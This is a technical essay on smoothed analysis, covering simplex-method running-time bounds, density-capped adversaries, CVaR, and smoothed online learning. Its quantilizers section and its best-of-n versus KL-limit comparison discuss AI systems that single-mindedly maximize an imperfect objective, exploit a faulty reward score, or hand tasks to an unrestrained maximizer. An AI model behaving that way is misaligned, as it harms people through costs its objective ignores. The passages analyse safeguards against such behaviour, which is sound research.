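Defenders can accept these objections and still argue that bad programs are isolated. On this view, the theorems show that exponential behaviour depends on fine coincidences among the numbers. If the average number of pivots over a program's neighbours is at most 10^8, then at most one neighbour in ten million can take 10^15 pivots. Someone who models a delivery network without thinking about pivot rules has no reason to produce such a program. The Gaussian noise only measures how fine the coincidences are, so it does not have to occur in real data.

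This is the best defence of the original explanation, but it is not convincing as it stands, because modellers deliberately build exact relations into their numbers. Zeros, repeated ones and balances that must hold exactly are all coincidences in the sense of the theorem. Bland's rule is exponentially slow on the cube with coefficients near 1/4, which needs no fine tuning apart from its zeros. To complete the defence, someone would have to prove that such patterns cannot slow down the rules that solvers use, and theorems about noise in every entry cannot establish that.

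### By-the-book analysis

Bach and colleagues propose a different kind of explanation, which they call by-the-book analysis. Researchers first use textbooks, source code, manuals and experiments to find out how programmers implement an algorithm and what its real inputs look like. They then choose a mathematical model whose assumptions match these observations as closely as possible, and prove a bound on the running time only after that. This order keeps theorists from picking whatever parameter makes a proof work and looking for a justification later.

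For the simplex method, they read the source code of the solvers Glop and HiGHS and the manuals of Gurobi and MOSEK, and interviewed developers. Their model uses three common features of solvers:

- *Tolerances.* Because solvers calculate with limited precision, they accept answers that violate a constraint slightly, typically by up to 10^−6.
- *Scaling.* Developers ask users to choose units that keep the numbers moderate. Gurobi's manual recommends non-zero coefficients between 0.001 and a million.
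- *Bound perturbations.* Solvers use the room that the tolerance gives them to shift limits or objective coefficients by small random amounts. This helps when many walls meet at one vertex and the method would otherwise pivot without moving.

In the model, every row of A has length at most 1, and A stays exactly as the user wrote it. The solver loosens each limit by a random amount between zero and the feasibility tolerance, t. It then follows shadow paths, the last of which leads from a random objective to the real one and stops when the two differ by no more than the optimality tolerance, s. The expected number of pivots is

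O( d^{1.5} ln(n) · √( (M/t) · ln( dκR ln(n) / (ts) ) ) ).

M is the *mean width* of the feasible region, which is the distance between two parallel planes that just enclose it, averaged over all directions. κ measures how strongly errors can grow when the solver calculates a vertex, and R bounds the range of the objective. κ and R appear only inside a logarithm, so even very large values have little effect.

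Here the solver supplies the randomness, so the theorem requires no noise in the data and holds for sparse programs. An adversary may choose the program, as long as the solver makes its random choices afterwards. The proof still uses techniques from smoothed analysis. As in Bach and Huiberts' work, noise keeps each vertex away from the walls it does not touch, and a random second objective helps ensure that most pivots make real progress.

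The theorem needs the shadow vertex rule with a random objective as well as random limits. Shifting the walls of the cube above by a millionth leaves the floor below the roof, so Bland's rule still takes its exponential path. For the 50-variable cube, which has a mean width below 6, tolerances of 10^−6 give an explicit bound of about 10^10 pivots for the final stage, from a feasible vertex to the optimum. Bland's rule can take about 10^15.

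### How well the new model fits practice

Bach and colleagues measured the mean width of programs from two standard test collections, MIPLIB 2017 and the older NETLIB. In MIPLIB, 165 programs had a mean width below 10,000 and 12 had a larger one. In NETLIB, 18 of the 58 programs measured were above 10,000. They suspect these are badly scaled but have not yet checked. They had to drop the other 56 NETLIB programs because the solver reported a problem as unbounded or infeasible. If a feasible region has infinite mean width, the bound is infinite too.

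Bach and colleagues consider a mean width of up to 1,000, tolerances of 10^−6 and an objective range below 10^9 reasonable. With these values, the explicit bound for the final stage is about 6 × 10^11 pivots for 100 variables and 1,000 constraints, whereas experience suggests about a thousand in total. The bound's dependence on the tolerance does not match experience either. Making the feasibility tolerance a hundred times larger divides the bound by about ten, and they know of no report of such a large effect. In their favour, practitioners had long found larger perturbations more effective without a theory to explain why.

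Several assumptions also depart from what solvers do. Most solvers use some form of the steepest-edge pivot rule. HiGHS applies its initial perturbations to the objective in the dual simplex method, and Glop has a similar option that is off by default. Both draw perturbations from uniform distributions, while the proof needs a distribution that falls off exponentially from its centre. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. In the example with 100 variables, it guarantees that a typical vertex clears the other walls by only about 4 × 10^−14, far less than the violations a solver tolerates. Bach and colleagues report most of these departures themselves. They also acknowledge that they switched to mean width from another measure of size during the proofs, although their method calls for settling the assumptions beforehand.

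### What is left of the original explanation

Spielman and Teng's argument fails to explain why solvers are fast because it assumes independent noise in every entry of the data, which is false for most linear programs. Sparse programs do not have noise in every entry, and there is little reason to expect the errors that do occur to be independent. Their theorem does, however, rule out the possibility, left open by average-case analysis, that the shadow vertex method is slow on nearly every program in some neighbourhood. This makes the method's exponential worst case much less alarming, although the theorem gives no guarantee for programs whose structure the noise would destroy.

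By-the-book analysis is a better explanation in one respect, because anyone can check a solver's source code for the randomness the analysis assumes. But its bound is hundreds of millions of times larger than observed pivot counts and applies to a pivot rule that solvers rarely use. Nobody has yet explained why the number of pivots grows almost linearly.

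## Adversaries limited in how far they can concentrate probability

Beier and Vöcking's model limits the probability density of each number in an input. Machine learning theorists put a similar limit on the whole input. With this limit, a developer can measure the average failure rate and use it to bound the failure rate when other people choose the inputs.

Let μ be the base distribution, such as the distribution of the inputs on which a developer tests a classifier. An *α-smooth adversary* may replace μ with any distribution P that satisfies

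P(A) ≤ μ(A)/α for every set A of inputs.

The density of the adversary's distribution P is nowhere more than 1/α times that of μ. If a set of inputs has probability 1 in 10,000 under μ and α = 0.01, the adversary can raise its probability to at most 1 in 100. When α = 1, the adversary has to use μ itself, which gives an average-case guarantee. As α falls towards zero, the guarantee approaches a worst-case one.

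*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) uses the uniform distribution as the base, while *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) allows any base distribution. Both papers write σ instead of α. In both, an adaptive adversary may choose a new distribution in every round after seeing the earlier inputs and responses, but every distribution must satisfy the same cap relative to the same μ.

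The cap also prevents the adversary from assigning probability to events that have probability zero under μ. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, use such a cap to evaluate medical prediction models. They warn that data from an emergency department cannot be used to determine how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, where some events occur that cannot occur in an emergency department. If even a small share of a hospital's cases are of a kind that μ excludes, the hospital's distribution violates the cap for every positive α.

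### Added noise as a special case

Uniform noise of width σ has density 1/σ, so an adversary who places the noise window anywhere between 0 and 1 is α-smooth with α = σ when μ is uniform on that interval. The adversary cannot exceed this cap by choosing the window at random, because an average of densities that are at most 1/σ is also at most 1/σ.

Gaussian noise can move an input outside the interval, so the base distribution μ must have tails that extend beyond it. If μ is flat between 0 and 1 and falls off beyond each end as the Gaussian does, then 1/α is about 1 + 0.4/σ, or 41 for σ = 0.01.

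An α-smooth adversary can also do things that noise prevents. In the earlier example of a hundred evenly spaced spikes, noise of width 0.01 keeps the smoothed running time to about 101 steps. An α-smooth adversary with α = 0.01 can put the maximum density of 100 on all the spikes at once and raise the running time to about 10,001 steps. The adversary's power depends only on the total probability of the bad inputs, not on how they are spaced. A guarantee against every α-smooth adversary therefore also holds against noise, but the converse is false.

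### From a base failure rate to a bound

Let F be the set of inputs on which the system fails, let ε = μ(F) be the base failure rate, and let p be the density of P relative to μ. Then

P(F) = ∫_F p dμ
≤ ∫_F (1/α) dμ
= ε/α.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the failure rate is at most min(1, ε/α).

The adversary can reach this bound. If ε is below α, it takes a set of inputs that contains F and has probability α under μ, and spreads all its probability over that set with density 1/α. A share ε/α of its probability then falls on failures. If ε is at least α, it can spread everything over failures alone. (When μ gives some single inputs positive probability, the adversary may have to use part of one input's share to make the set exactly the right size.)

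For a system that fails on one input in a million under the base distribution, the bound gives:

| α | 1/α | Highest failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10^−6 | 0.01 |
| 10^−3 | 1,000 | 10^−3 | 10 |
| 10^−6 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

The last column also holds for adaptive adversaries, as long as the system does not change and a failure depends only on the current input. This is because each round has a failure probability of at most ε/α whatever happened before, and expected values add up.

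The bound holds regardless of what the failures look like or how the system works, but it has to allow for an adversary who knows exactly which inputs fail. People who favour certain inputs for reasons unrelated to the system's weaknesses will usually cause a failure rate far below ε/α.

### When some failures are worse than others

Many failures can be measured by a loss L(x), such as the amount of money lost or the number of steps taken. The highest expected loss that an α-smooth adversary can cause is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the base distribution.

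To see why, choose any threshold η and write (L − η)₊ for the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. The loss is never more than η plus this excess, and the cap on density limits the expected excess:

E_P[L] ≤ η + E_P[(L − η)₊] ≤ η + E_μ[(L − η)₊]/α.

The right-hand side is smallest when η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α of inputs from the rest. It then equals the average loss over that fraction, which is exactly the expected loss an adversary causes by spreading its probability evenly over those inputs. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) gives the same formula as a limiting case of a more general duality, in which the worst-case expected loss over nearby distributions equals a measure of the loss in the tail of the original distribution.

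For example, the algorithm that needs 10,000 steps on a plateau of width 0.001 needs only one step elsewhere. With α = 0.01, the plateau makes up a tenth of the worst hundredth of inputs, so the CVaR is 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 1,001 steps. This is also the smoothed running time for noise of width 0.01, because the plateau is a single interval. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the CVaR is min(1, ε/α).

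Duchi and Namkoong also describe the α-smooth distributions as subpopulations. P satisfies the cap exactly when μ is a mixture that contains P with a weight of at least α. Suppose a speech recognizer misunderstands 2 per cent of its users' requests, and people with a particular accent make 10 per cent of the requests. The error rate for those people is then at most 20 per cent. This bound holds even if nobody knows who belongs to the group. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) use that property in *DORO* to train models for groups that the training data do not identify.

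CVaR can be too pessimistic because the worst fraction α may not resemble any real group or any change that could happen. Subbaswamy and Saria's team therefore let the user hold part of the distribution fixed. Suppose a diagnostic model fails on every patient over 90 and on no one else, and these patients make up 1 per cent of the population. With α = 0.01, the failure rate can rise to 100 per cent if the mix of patients can change, but it cannot exceed 1 per cent if the age distribution stays fixed and only the way doctors order tests can change.

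CVaR is also sensitive to errors in the data. Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Models trained to minimise CVaR were less accurate than ordinary ones, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Both problems largely went away when they removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst. Data errors also distort evaluation. If one test label in a thousand is wrong, a perfect classifier disagrees with exactly those labels, and at α = 0.001 its measured failure rate is 100 per cent.

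### Selection power

The number 1/α also measures how much an adversary could have searched. Suppose someone draws inputs from μ one at a time and accepts an input x with probability αp(x), which the cap keeps at or below 1. The first input they accept has distribution P, and finding it takes 1/α draws on average. So an adversary with α = 0.001 can select inputs about as well as someone who searches through about a thousand draws from μ for one that suits them.

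A simpler kind of selection is to draw exactly n inputs and keep the one with the highest score. The chosen input can only belong to a set A if at least one of the n draws does, so

P(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − μ(A))^n ≤ n · μ(A).

Choosing the best of n draws therefore satisfies the cap with α = 1/n, whatever the score measures. The failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n, with equality when the score ranks every failing input above every non-failing one. With ε = 10^−6, the best of a thousand draws fails with probability at most 0.0009995, almost exactly ε/α. The best of a million fails with probability at most 0.63, while ε/α is 1, because a million draws sometimes contain no failing input.

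Developers apply the same procedure to the answers of language models. The model generates n answers to a prompt, and a second model, trained to predict people's preferences, picks the one with the highest score. Here μ is the distribution of the first model's answers, and the scoring model takes the place of the adversary, since it may mistakenly give a harmful answer the highest score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the ratio (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p, where p is the original probability of an answer, to bound how far selection moves the model's answers from their original distribution. For p = 10^−6 and n = 1,000 the ratio is 999.5. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer version that picks among the n answers at random, favouring high scores. The cap of n also applies to this version because it returns one of n draws.

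An adversary's power to select inputs can also be measured in bits. Suppose a computer draws 2^b inputs at random and the adversary only chooses which one to use. Stating that choice takes b bits, and the cap is 2^b. Each further bit doubles the bound on the failure rate, and for ε = 10^−6 about 20 bits are enough to raise it to 1. Twenty bits is very little freedom, roughly that of choosing two words from a list of a thousand. If the base distribution fills two blanks in a prompt with random words from such a list, a user who can choose both words can pick the one combination in a million that fails.

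### Quantilizers

The same bound appears in a proposal for AI systems that pursue a goal less single-mindedly. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, was concerned about systems that choose whichever action scores highest on an imperfect measure of what people want. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

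Taylor's alternative is the *quantilizer*. It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 0.01, it takes a random action from the best 1 per cent of what a person might do. Its density is 1/q on those actions and zero on the rest, so it satisfies the cap with α = q.

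Her theorem bounds costs that the utility function leaves out. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of action a. For every such cost function, the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. No method of choosing actions that meets this bound for every cost function has a higher expected utility than the q-quantilizer.

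Both parts follow from the cap. For the first, expected cost is an average of c weighted by density, and no weight exceeds 1/q times its original value. For the second, if the cost is 1 on some set of actions and 0 elsewhere, the condition requires the set's probability to be at most 1/q times its base probability. This must hold for every set, so only methods that satisfy the cap are allowed. The best of these assigns the maximum density to the actions with the highest utility until the total probability reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does. The argument is the same as for CVaR, with utility in place of loss.

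A q-quantilizer exercises log₂(1/q) bits of choice and leaves the rest to the base distribution. At q = 1/1,024 that is 10 bits, the same as picking one of 1,024 random suggestions. MIRI adds that the design could prevent a system from handing its task to a second system that maximizes without restraint. If the base distribution gives that step probability 10^−9, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it with probability at most 10^−7.

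An unrestricted maximizer puts all its probability on one action. When the base distribution is continuous, a single action has probability zero, so the maximizer violates the cap for every positive α. When the actions are 100-word texts, with each word drawn from a thousand equally likely words, a given text has probability 10^−300, so α can be positive but is too small to give a useful guarantee. A maximizer may choose a harmless action, but even a very low average failure rate is no reason to expect that it will.

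The theorem limits costs only relative to the base distribution, so the base has to be safe to begin with. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, gives a reason to expect this when the base imitates the person who specified the goal. That person may forget to penalise some possible failures, but should not overlook mistakes that they often make themselves. MIRI mentions two situations in which quantilizers still do badly:

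- *Actions with very large effects.* Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually lose £1,000 and half gain £1,000. The base distribution breaks even overall, but its expected cost, counting only the losses, is £500. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is then at most £5,000, which is no help when no action can lose more than £1,000.
- *Repeated decisions.* Applying the cap to each decision separately does not impose the same cap on the whole sequence. If a trading system buys or sells at random under the base distribution, a 1/2-quantilizer can determine each trade completely. Over 20 trades it can choose one exact sequence out of about a million. When the cost of the sequence is the sum of separate costs for each trade, it can still no more than double, but a cost that depends on the pattern of trades can grow a millionfold.

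### A cap on average divergence is much weaker

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually limit how far it drifts from its original version. The usual measure is an average, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖μ) = E_P[ln p(x)].

If the density p never exceeds 1,000, the KL divergence is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9. But the density can exceed 1,000 on some inputs even when the KL divergence is 6.9, because a very high density on a few inputs can be offset by a low density on many others.

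Suppose an adversary with a KL limit wants to raise the failure probability from ε to δ. The cheapest way is to multiply the density by δ/ε everywhere in F and by (1 − δ)/(1 − ε) everywhere else, since any unevenness within either region would increase the divergence. This costs

δ ln(δ/ε) + (1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/(1 − ε)).

When ε is tiny, this is almost exactly δ ln(1/ε) − H(δ), where H(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) is never more than 0.7. With ε = 10^−6, ln(1/ε) is 13.8. Setting the cost equal to ln 1000 gives

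δ = (6.91 + H(δ))/13.82,

and the solution is δ ≈ 0.55. The density on the failing inputs is then 550,000, while the remaining inputs keep 45 per cent of their original probability. A density cap of 1,000 would have limited the failure probability to 0.001.

The next table compares the two kinds of limit for ε = 10^−6.

| Limit K | Highest failure rate if density ≤ K | Highest failure rate if KL ≤ ln K |
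|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0000011 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.55 |

Reducing the failure rate ε under the base distribution also helps much less under a KL limit than under a density cap. For K = 1,000, reducing ε from 10^−6 to 10^−12 lowers the highest failure rate by a factor of a million under the density cap, but only from 0.55 to 0.27 under the KL limit.

This matters when comparing methods that look equivalent by KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares choosing the best of n answers with reinforcement learning under a KL limit of ln n. Suppose a faulty score gives 1 to every harmful answer and 0 to all others, and the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million times. Choosing the best of a thousand answers returns a harmful one with probability 0.001. The policy that maximizes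 the expected score under a KL limit of ln 1000 returns one with probability 0.55, because it reweights the answers as described above.

The KL divergence of best-of-n selection does not determine the density cap either. The paper bounds that divergence by ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. This bound alone does not rule out a failure rate of 0.48.

The same paper also bounds the *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures indexed by a parameter called the order. Higher orders give more weight to high densities, and order 1 is the KL divergence. As the order goes to infinity, the bound for best-of-n selection approaches ln n, the logarithm of the density cap. If the order-2 divergence is at most ln K, the average of p² under μ is at most K, so the failure rate is at most √(Kε), or 0.032 for K = 1,000 and ε = 10^−6.

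Replacing a cap on density with a limit on squared density can therefore change the guarantee a great deal. Zhai and colleagues also train models against the set of distributions for which the average of (p − 1)² stays below a limit. They set the limit high enough to include every subpopulation of share α. At α = 0.001, the set includes distributions under which our system, with a base failure rate of one in a million, fails 99.9 per cent of the time.

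### The cost of dimension

When the randomness comes from noise, the number of coordinates in an input largely determines α. Suppose an input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, μ is uniform, and noise spreads the adversary's choice evenly over a cube of side 0.1. The cube has volume 0.1^d, so the density on it is 1/α = 10^d.

| d | 1/α | Bits of choice | Bound for ε = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|
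| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 10^6 | 20 | 1 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 332 | 1 |

The bound is useful with three coordinates but vacuous with 100, even though the noise is equally large relative to each coordinate. In 100 dimensions, choosing where to put the small cube gives the adversary as much selection power as searching through 10^100 random inputs.

The bound is weak in high dimensions partly because a low average failure rate really does guarantee little there. Suppose the system fails everywhere inside a cube of side 0.87. In 100 dimensions that cube has a volume of 0.87^100, or about one in a million, so tests on uniformly random inputs would almost never reveal a failure. Yet the noise cube of side 0.1 fits inside it, and an adversary who places it there makes the system fail every time.

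The bounds for the simplex method are polynomial in d because their proofs use more than the volume of the bad set. The inputs that slow the method down lie close to particular surfaces, and noise in any direction that crosses such a thin region tends to carry the input out of it. Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake (2023) base a condition on this idea in *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems*, which studies systems whose behaviour changes abruptly at flat boundaries, such as a robot hand making contact with an object. They note that Gaussian noise of size σ gives an α of order only σ^d, and that the standard assumption leads to learning guarantees that worsen exponentially with the dimension.

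Their replacement, *directional smoothness*, requires that for some s > 0 the input lies within distance t of any given hyperplane with probability at most t/s. By the hyperplane bound from Manthey's lecture notes, Gaussian noise meets this condition with s = σ. If σ = 0.01 and a system fails only within distance 0.000001 of one of ten hyperplanes, its failure probability is at most about one in a thousand in any number of dimensions. A developer can use this bound only after establishing that the failures lie along such boundaries. The bound does not apply to the failing cube of side 0.87, which is wide in every direction.

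## Learning from inputs chosen by a smooth adversary

The bound ε/α applies to a system that stays the same while other people choose its inputs. A spam filter that updates itself after every message has no single base failure rate, because its rule keeps changing. Theorists study such systems as *online learning*. In each round, the adversary chooses an input, and the learner predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, then sees the correct label and may change its rule.

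No learner can promise few mistakes in general, because the labels may follow no pattern. The usual measure is therefore *regret*, the learner's total number of mistakes minus that of the best fixed rule in a given class, chosen in hindsight:

regret = Σ 1[ŷ_t ≠ y_t] − min Σ 1[h(x_t) ≠ y_t], over all rules h in the class.

The sums run over T rounds. In round t, x_t is the input, y_t its label and ŷ_t the prediction, and 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a filter makes 130 mistakes on 1,000 messages and the best rule in the class would have made 100, the filter's regret is 30. Learning succeeds if regret grows more slowly than T, because the average number of extra mistakes per round then shrinks towards zero.

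### Threshold rules and binary search

A threshold rule on [0,1] labels an input 1 if it is at least θ and 0 otherwise, as when a lender approves every applicant whose score reaches a cutoff. The *VC dimension* v, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the flexibility of a class of rules by the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have v = 1 because they can give a single point either label, but cannot label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. Rules that label points 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it have v = 2 because they can label two points in every possible way, but cannot label the outer two of three points 1 and the middle one 0.

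When the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, regret of order √(vT) is possible for every class with finite v. An adversary who may choose any input can prevent this even for thresholds. The adversary sets each label by a fair coin toss and always chooses the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still lie. The first input is 1/2. If its label is 1, the threshold is at most 1/2 and the next input is 1/4. If its label is 0, the next input is 3/4. On average, any learner gets half its predictions wrong, but some threshold fits every label, so the expected regret after T rounds is T/2.

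The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the largest number of rounds for which an adversary can play this game with every sequence of labels fitting some rule in the class. It is about log₂ n for thresholds on a grid of n inputs and infinite for thresholds on the whole interval. The adversary can force endless mistakes only if inputs have unlimited precision. If they have 20 decimal places, binary search ends after about 66 rounds.

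An α-smooth adversary draws each input from a distribution whose density is at most 1/α times that of a base distribution μ. Even with unlimited precision, it cannot keep forcing a mistake on every input. Suppose μ is uniform on [0,1] and some threshold labels every input correctly. The learner tracks the interval where that threshold could lie and predicts with the midpoint. Each mistake rules out at least half of the interval, so after j mistakes its width is at most 2^−j. The learner can only make another mistake if the next input falls inside the interval, which has probability at most 2^−j/α.

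With α = 0.01 and a million rounds, the remaining interval is narrower than 10^−8 after 27 mistakes. The adversary then has a probability below one in a million of choosing a point in that interval in each round, so the learner makes less than one further mistake on average and fewer than 28 in total. An unrestricted adversary using binary search would cause half a million.

### A learner for arbitrary labels

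This halving strategy fails if no threshold fits all the labels, because one wrong label can rule out the best threshold. Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari brought smoothed adversaries into online learning in 2011 and asked whether a finite VC dimension is enough for low regret. Nika Haghtalab proved in 2018 that it is when the adversary is oblivious. For adaptive adversaries, the best bounds still depended on a different measure of complexity that can be infinite even when v is small. Haghtalab and colleagues closed this gap with a learner that knows μ and α and has two parts:

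- *A finite list of rules.* Every rule in the class agrees with some rule on the list except on a set of probability at most δ under μ. For thresholds and a uniform μ, the multiples of δ will do. In general (41/δ)^v rules are enough.
- *The Hedge algorithm.* Hedge gives each listed rule a weight. In each round it follows a rule picked at random in proportion to the weights, then lowers the weights of the rules that were wrong. With N rules on the list, its expected regret relative to the best of them is at most √(T ln(N)/2), whatever the adversary does.

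The best rule in the class can do better than the best rule on the list only on inputs where it disagrees with its nearest listed rule. If both rules are fixed in advance, the expected number of such inputs is at most Tδ/α. But regret is measured against the best rule chosen after all the inputs have appeared, so the proof has to bound the largest number of inputs that fall in any one of infinitely many regions of disagreement. An adaptive adversary can see where earlier inputs landed and aim there again, so the usual arguments for independent inputs do not apply.

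### The coupling argument

Haghtalab and colleagues solve this problem with a *coupling*, which generates two random quantities together so that they are related in a useful way while each keeps its own distribution. Suppose that in some round the adversary has chosen a distribution P with density p relative to μ. One can generate its input X by the search through draws from μ described in the previous section, with a limit of k draws:

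1. Draw Z₁, …, Z_k independently from μ.
2. Accept each Zᵢ with probability αp(Zᵢ).
3. Let X be the first accepted draw. If there is none, draw X separately from P.

X has distribution P, exactly as the adversary intended, because a draw passes step 2 with probability α, and both passes and lands in a set A with probability ∫_A αp dμ = αP(A). X is also one of the k draws from μ unless all of them fail step 2, which has probability

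(1 − α)^k ≤ e^(−αk).

For α = 0.01 and an error of 10^−6, the bound e^(−αk) gives k = 1,382, and the exact expression gives 1,375. So about 1,400 draws from μ will almost certainly include one that can replace the adversary's input, whichever distribution the adversary picked.

The argument extends to adaptive adversaries because step 1 does not involve P. Each round uses k fresh draws, and the adversary's knowledge of the past affects only which of them pass step 2, so all Tk draws are still independent draws from μ. With probability at least 1 − Te^(−αk), they include every input the adversary uses.

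When the draws include all the inputs, every region of disagreement contains at least as many draws as inputs. The largest number of inputs in any such region is therefore at most the largest number of draws in one, which standard VC theory bounds because the draws are independent.

For thresholds with T = 10^6 and α = 0.01, setting k = 2,764 keeps the probability that any input is missing from the pool below 10^−6. The pool has about 2.8 billion draws. If δ is one divided by that number, an interval of width δ contains one draw on average, and the interval with the most draws almost certainly contains fewer than 20. The list has about 2.8 billion thresholds, and the logarithm of that number is 21.7, so Hedge's regret is at most about 3,300. The learner's total regret is therefore at most about 3,320, or one extra mistake in 300 rounds, even if the labels are arbitrary.

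For a general class, the same choice of δ, roughly α/T, gives regret of order √(Tv log(T/α)). The crowded regions add only about v log(T/α).

Haghtalab and colleagues also apply the coupling to a problem in which an adversary presents T vectors of length at most 1, one at a time. An algorithm must give each vector a plus or minus sign before seeing the next, while keeping every coordinate of the running sum small. If the adversary draws each vector from a distribution that is α-smooth and spreads equally in all directions, the largest coordinate grows only like log²(Tn/α), where n is the number of coordinates. Smoothness alone is not enough, because without the condition on directions, an adversary with α = 1/(20n²T²) can force the largest coordinate up to order √(T/n), the same as in the worst case.

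### Why only the logarithm of 1/α enters

A fixed system keeps failing on the same inputs, so the adversary can raise its failure rate from ε to as much as ε/α. A learner that sees the correct labels can stop repeating a mistake. Its regret bound depends on α only through the precision of the list, and Hedge's bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. With a million rounds, lowering α from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises ln(T/α) from 18.4 to 23.0, which increases the regret bound by 12 per cent.

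The difference is largest in high dimensions. In the earlier example with 100-dimensional noise, 1/α was 10^100 and the bound ε/α was useless, but over a million rounds ln(T/α) is only 244. Linear rules in 100 dimensions have v = 101, so the regret bound is about 157,000, ignoring constants. This guarantee is weak but not empty, and the bound on extra mistakes per round keeps falling as T grows.

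No learner can avoid the logarithm altogether. Suppose [0,1] is divided into 1/α cells of width α. The uniform distribution on any one cell is α-smooth, so an adversary can choose any cell in each round and run a binary search over the cells for about log₂(1/α) rounds, or six for α = 0.01. By combining v such games, Haghtalab and colleagues construct classes of VC dimension v on which even an oblivious adversary can force any learner to have regret of order at least √(Tv log(1/(αv))).

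Hedge is impractical, however, because with v = 10 and δ = 10^−8, the list could have 10^96 rules. Theorists therefore look for learners that use *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on a given set of labelled examples. Standard software often does this well in practice. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren showed in 2016 that against an unrestricted adversary, even a perfect ERM routine does not make online learning tractable.

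A learner can use ERM against an α-smooth adversary with a known μ, but with more regret. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, analyse *follow the perturbed leader*, which runs ERM on a randomly perturbed objective. Its regret grows like α^(−1/4). Lowering α from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies that factor by 3.2, while Hedge's bound rises by 12 per cent.

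### When the learner does not know the base distribution

A learner needs to know μ to build its list, but often nobody does. A lender, for example, may believe that no month's applicants differ too much from some general mix, but be unable to describe that mix. A weaker assumption is that there is some μ, which the learner need not know, for which every round's distribution satisfies the cap.

Thresholds show how this ignorance hurts the learner. Suppose the adversary tosses m coins in advance and finds the m inputs that binary search would visit if the results were the labels. Let μ give half its probability to the input 0, which carries no information, and split the other half equally among these m secret inputs. In each round, the adversary presents the next secret input with probability 1/(2αm), which the cap allows, and the input 0 otherwise. The learner can only guess the label of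 each new secret input.

With T = 10^6, α = 0.01 and m = 7,071, a new secret input appears about once in 141 rounds. The adversary uses roughly all of them and causes about 3,500 mistakes. A learner that knew μ could choose its predictions so that each mistake halves the probability, under μ, of the inputs whose labels are still uncertain, and would make fewer than 28 mistakes, as before.

In general, this construction forces on the order of √(T/α) mistakes. Moïse Blanchard proved in 2025 that for some classes of VC dimension v, every learner without access to μ has regret of order √(vT/α), unless α is close to 1. The regret then depends on the adversary's power, 1/α, through a square root instead of a logarithm.

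Learners can still succeed by using past inputs as a substitute for μ. If two rules have agreed on nearly all past inputs, the adversary has rarely chosen inputs on which they disagree. It can cause mistakes by choosing such inputs, but each one joins the past data, and the cap prevents the adversary from finding new regions of disagreement indefinitely. Adam Block and co-authors showed in 2024 that plain ERM on the past data has regret of order √(vT/α), up to logarithmic factors, if some rule in the class produces the labels.

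ERM fails when the labels are arbitrary, even if there is only one possible input. Suppose the class contains "always 0" and "always 1", and the adversary always gives the label that the current best rule does not predict. ERM is wrong in every round, but one of the two rules is right at least half the time, so the regret is at least T/2. Blanchard's 2025 algorithm, R-Cover, repeatedly builds lists of rules from past inputs. It achieves regret of order √(vT/α), up to logarithms, with arbitrary labels, but it is not computationally efficient.

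Voitovych and colleagues gave the first efficient learner for this setting. In each round, the learner subtracts a fresh Gaussian number with standard deviation 1 from every past label, which is either −1 or 1, and finds the rule that best fits the altered labels. About 16 per cent of the labels change sign each time, so the adversary cannot predict which of two nearly tied rules the learner will choose. The learner makes one ERM call per round and does not need μ, α or T as inputs. Its regret is of order v√(T/α), up to logarithms, which exceeds the best possible by a factor of √v.

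The table compares the bounds for v = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and, in the last two columns, logarithms.

| α | Known μ: √(Tv ln(T/α)) | Unknown μ: √(vT/α) | Unknown μ, efficient: v√(T/α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13,600 | 31,600 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 15,200 | 316,000 | 1,000,000 |

At α = 0.0001, the efficient learner's bound equals the number of rounds, so it doesn't guarantee anything yet. A learner that knows μ needs about 2.4 million rounds at this α to bring the bound below one extra mistake per hundred rounds. A learner that doesn't know μ needs a billion rounds, even with the best possible bound.

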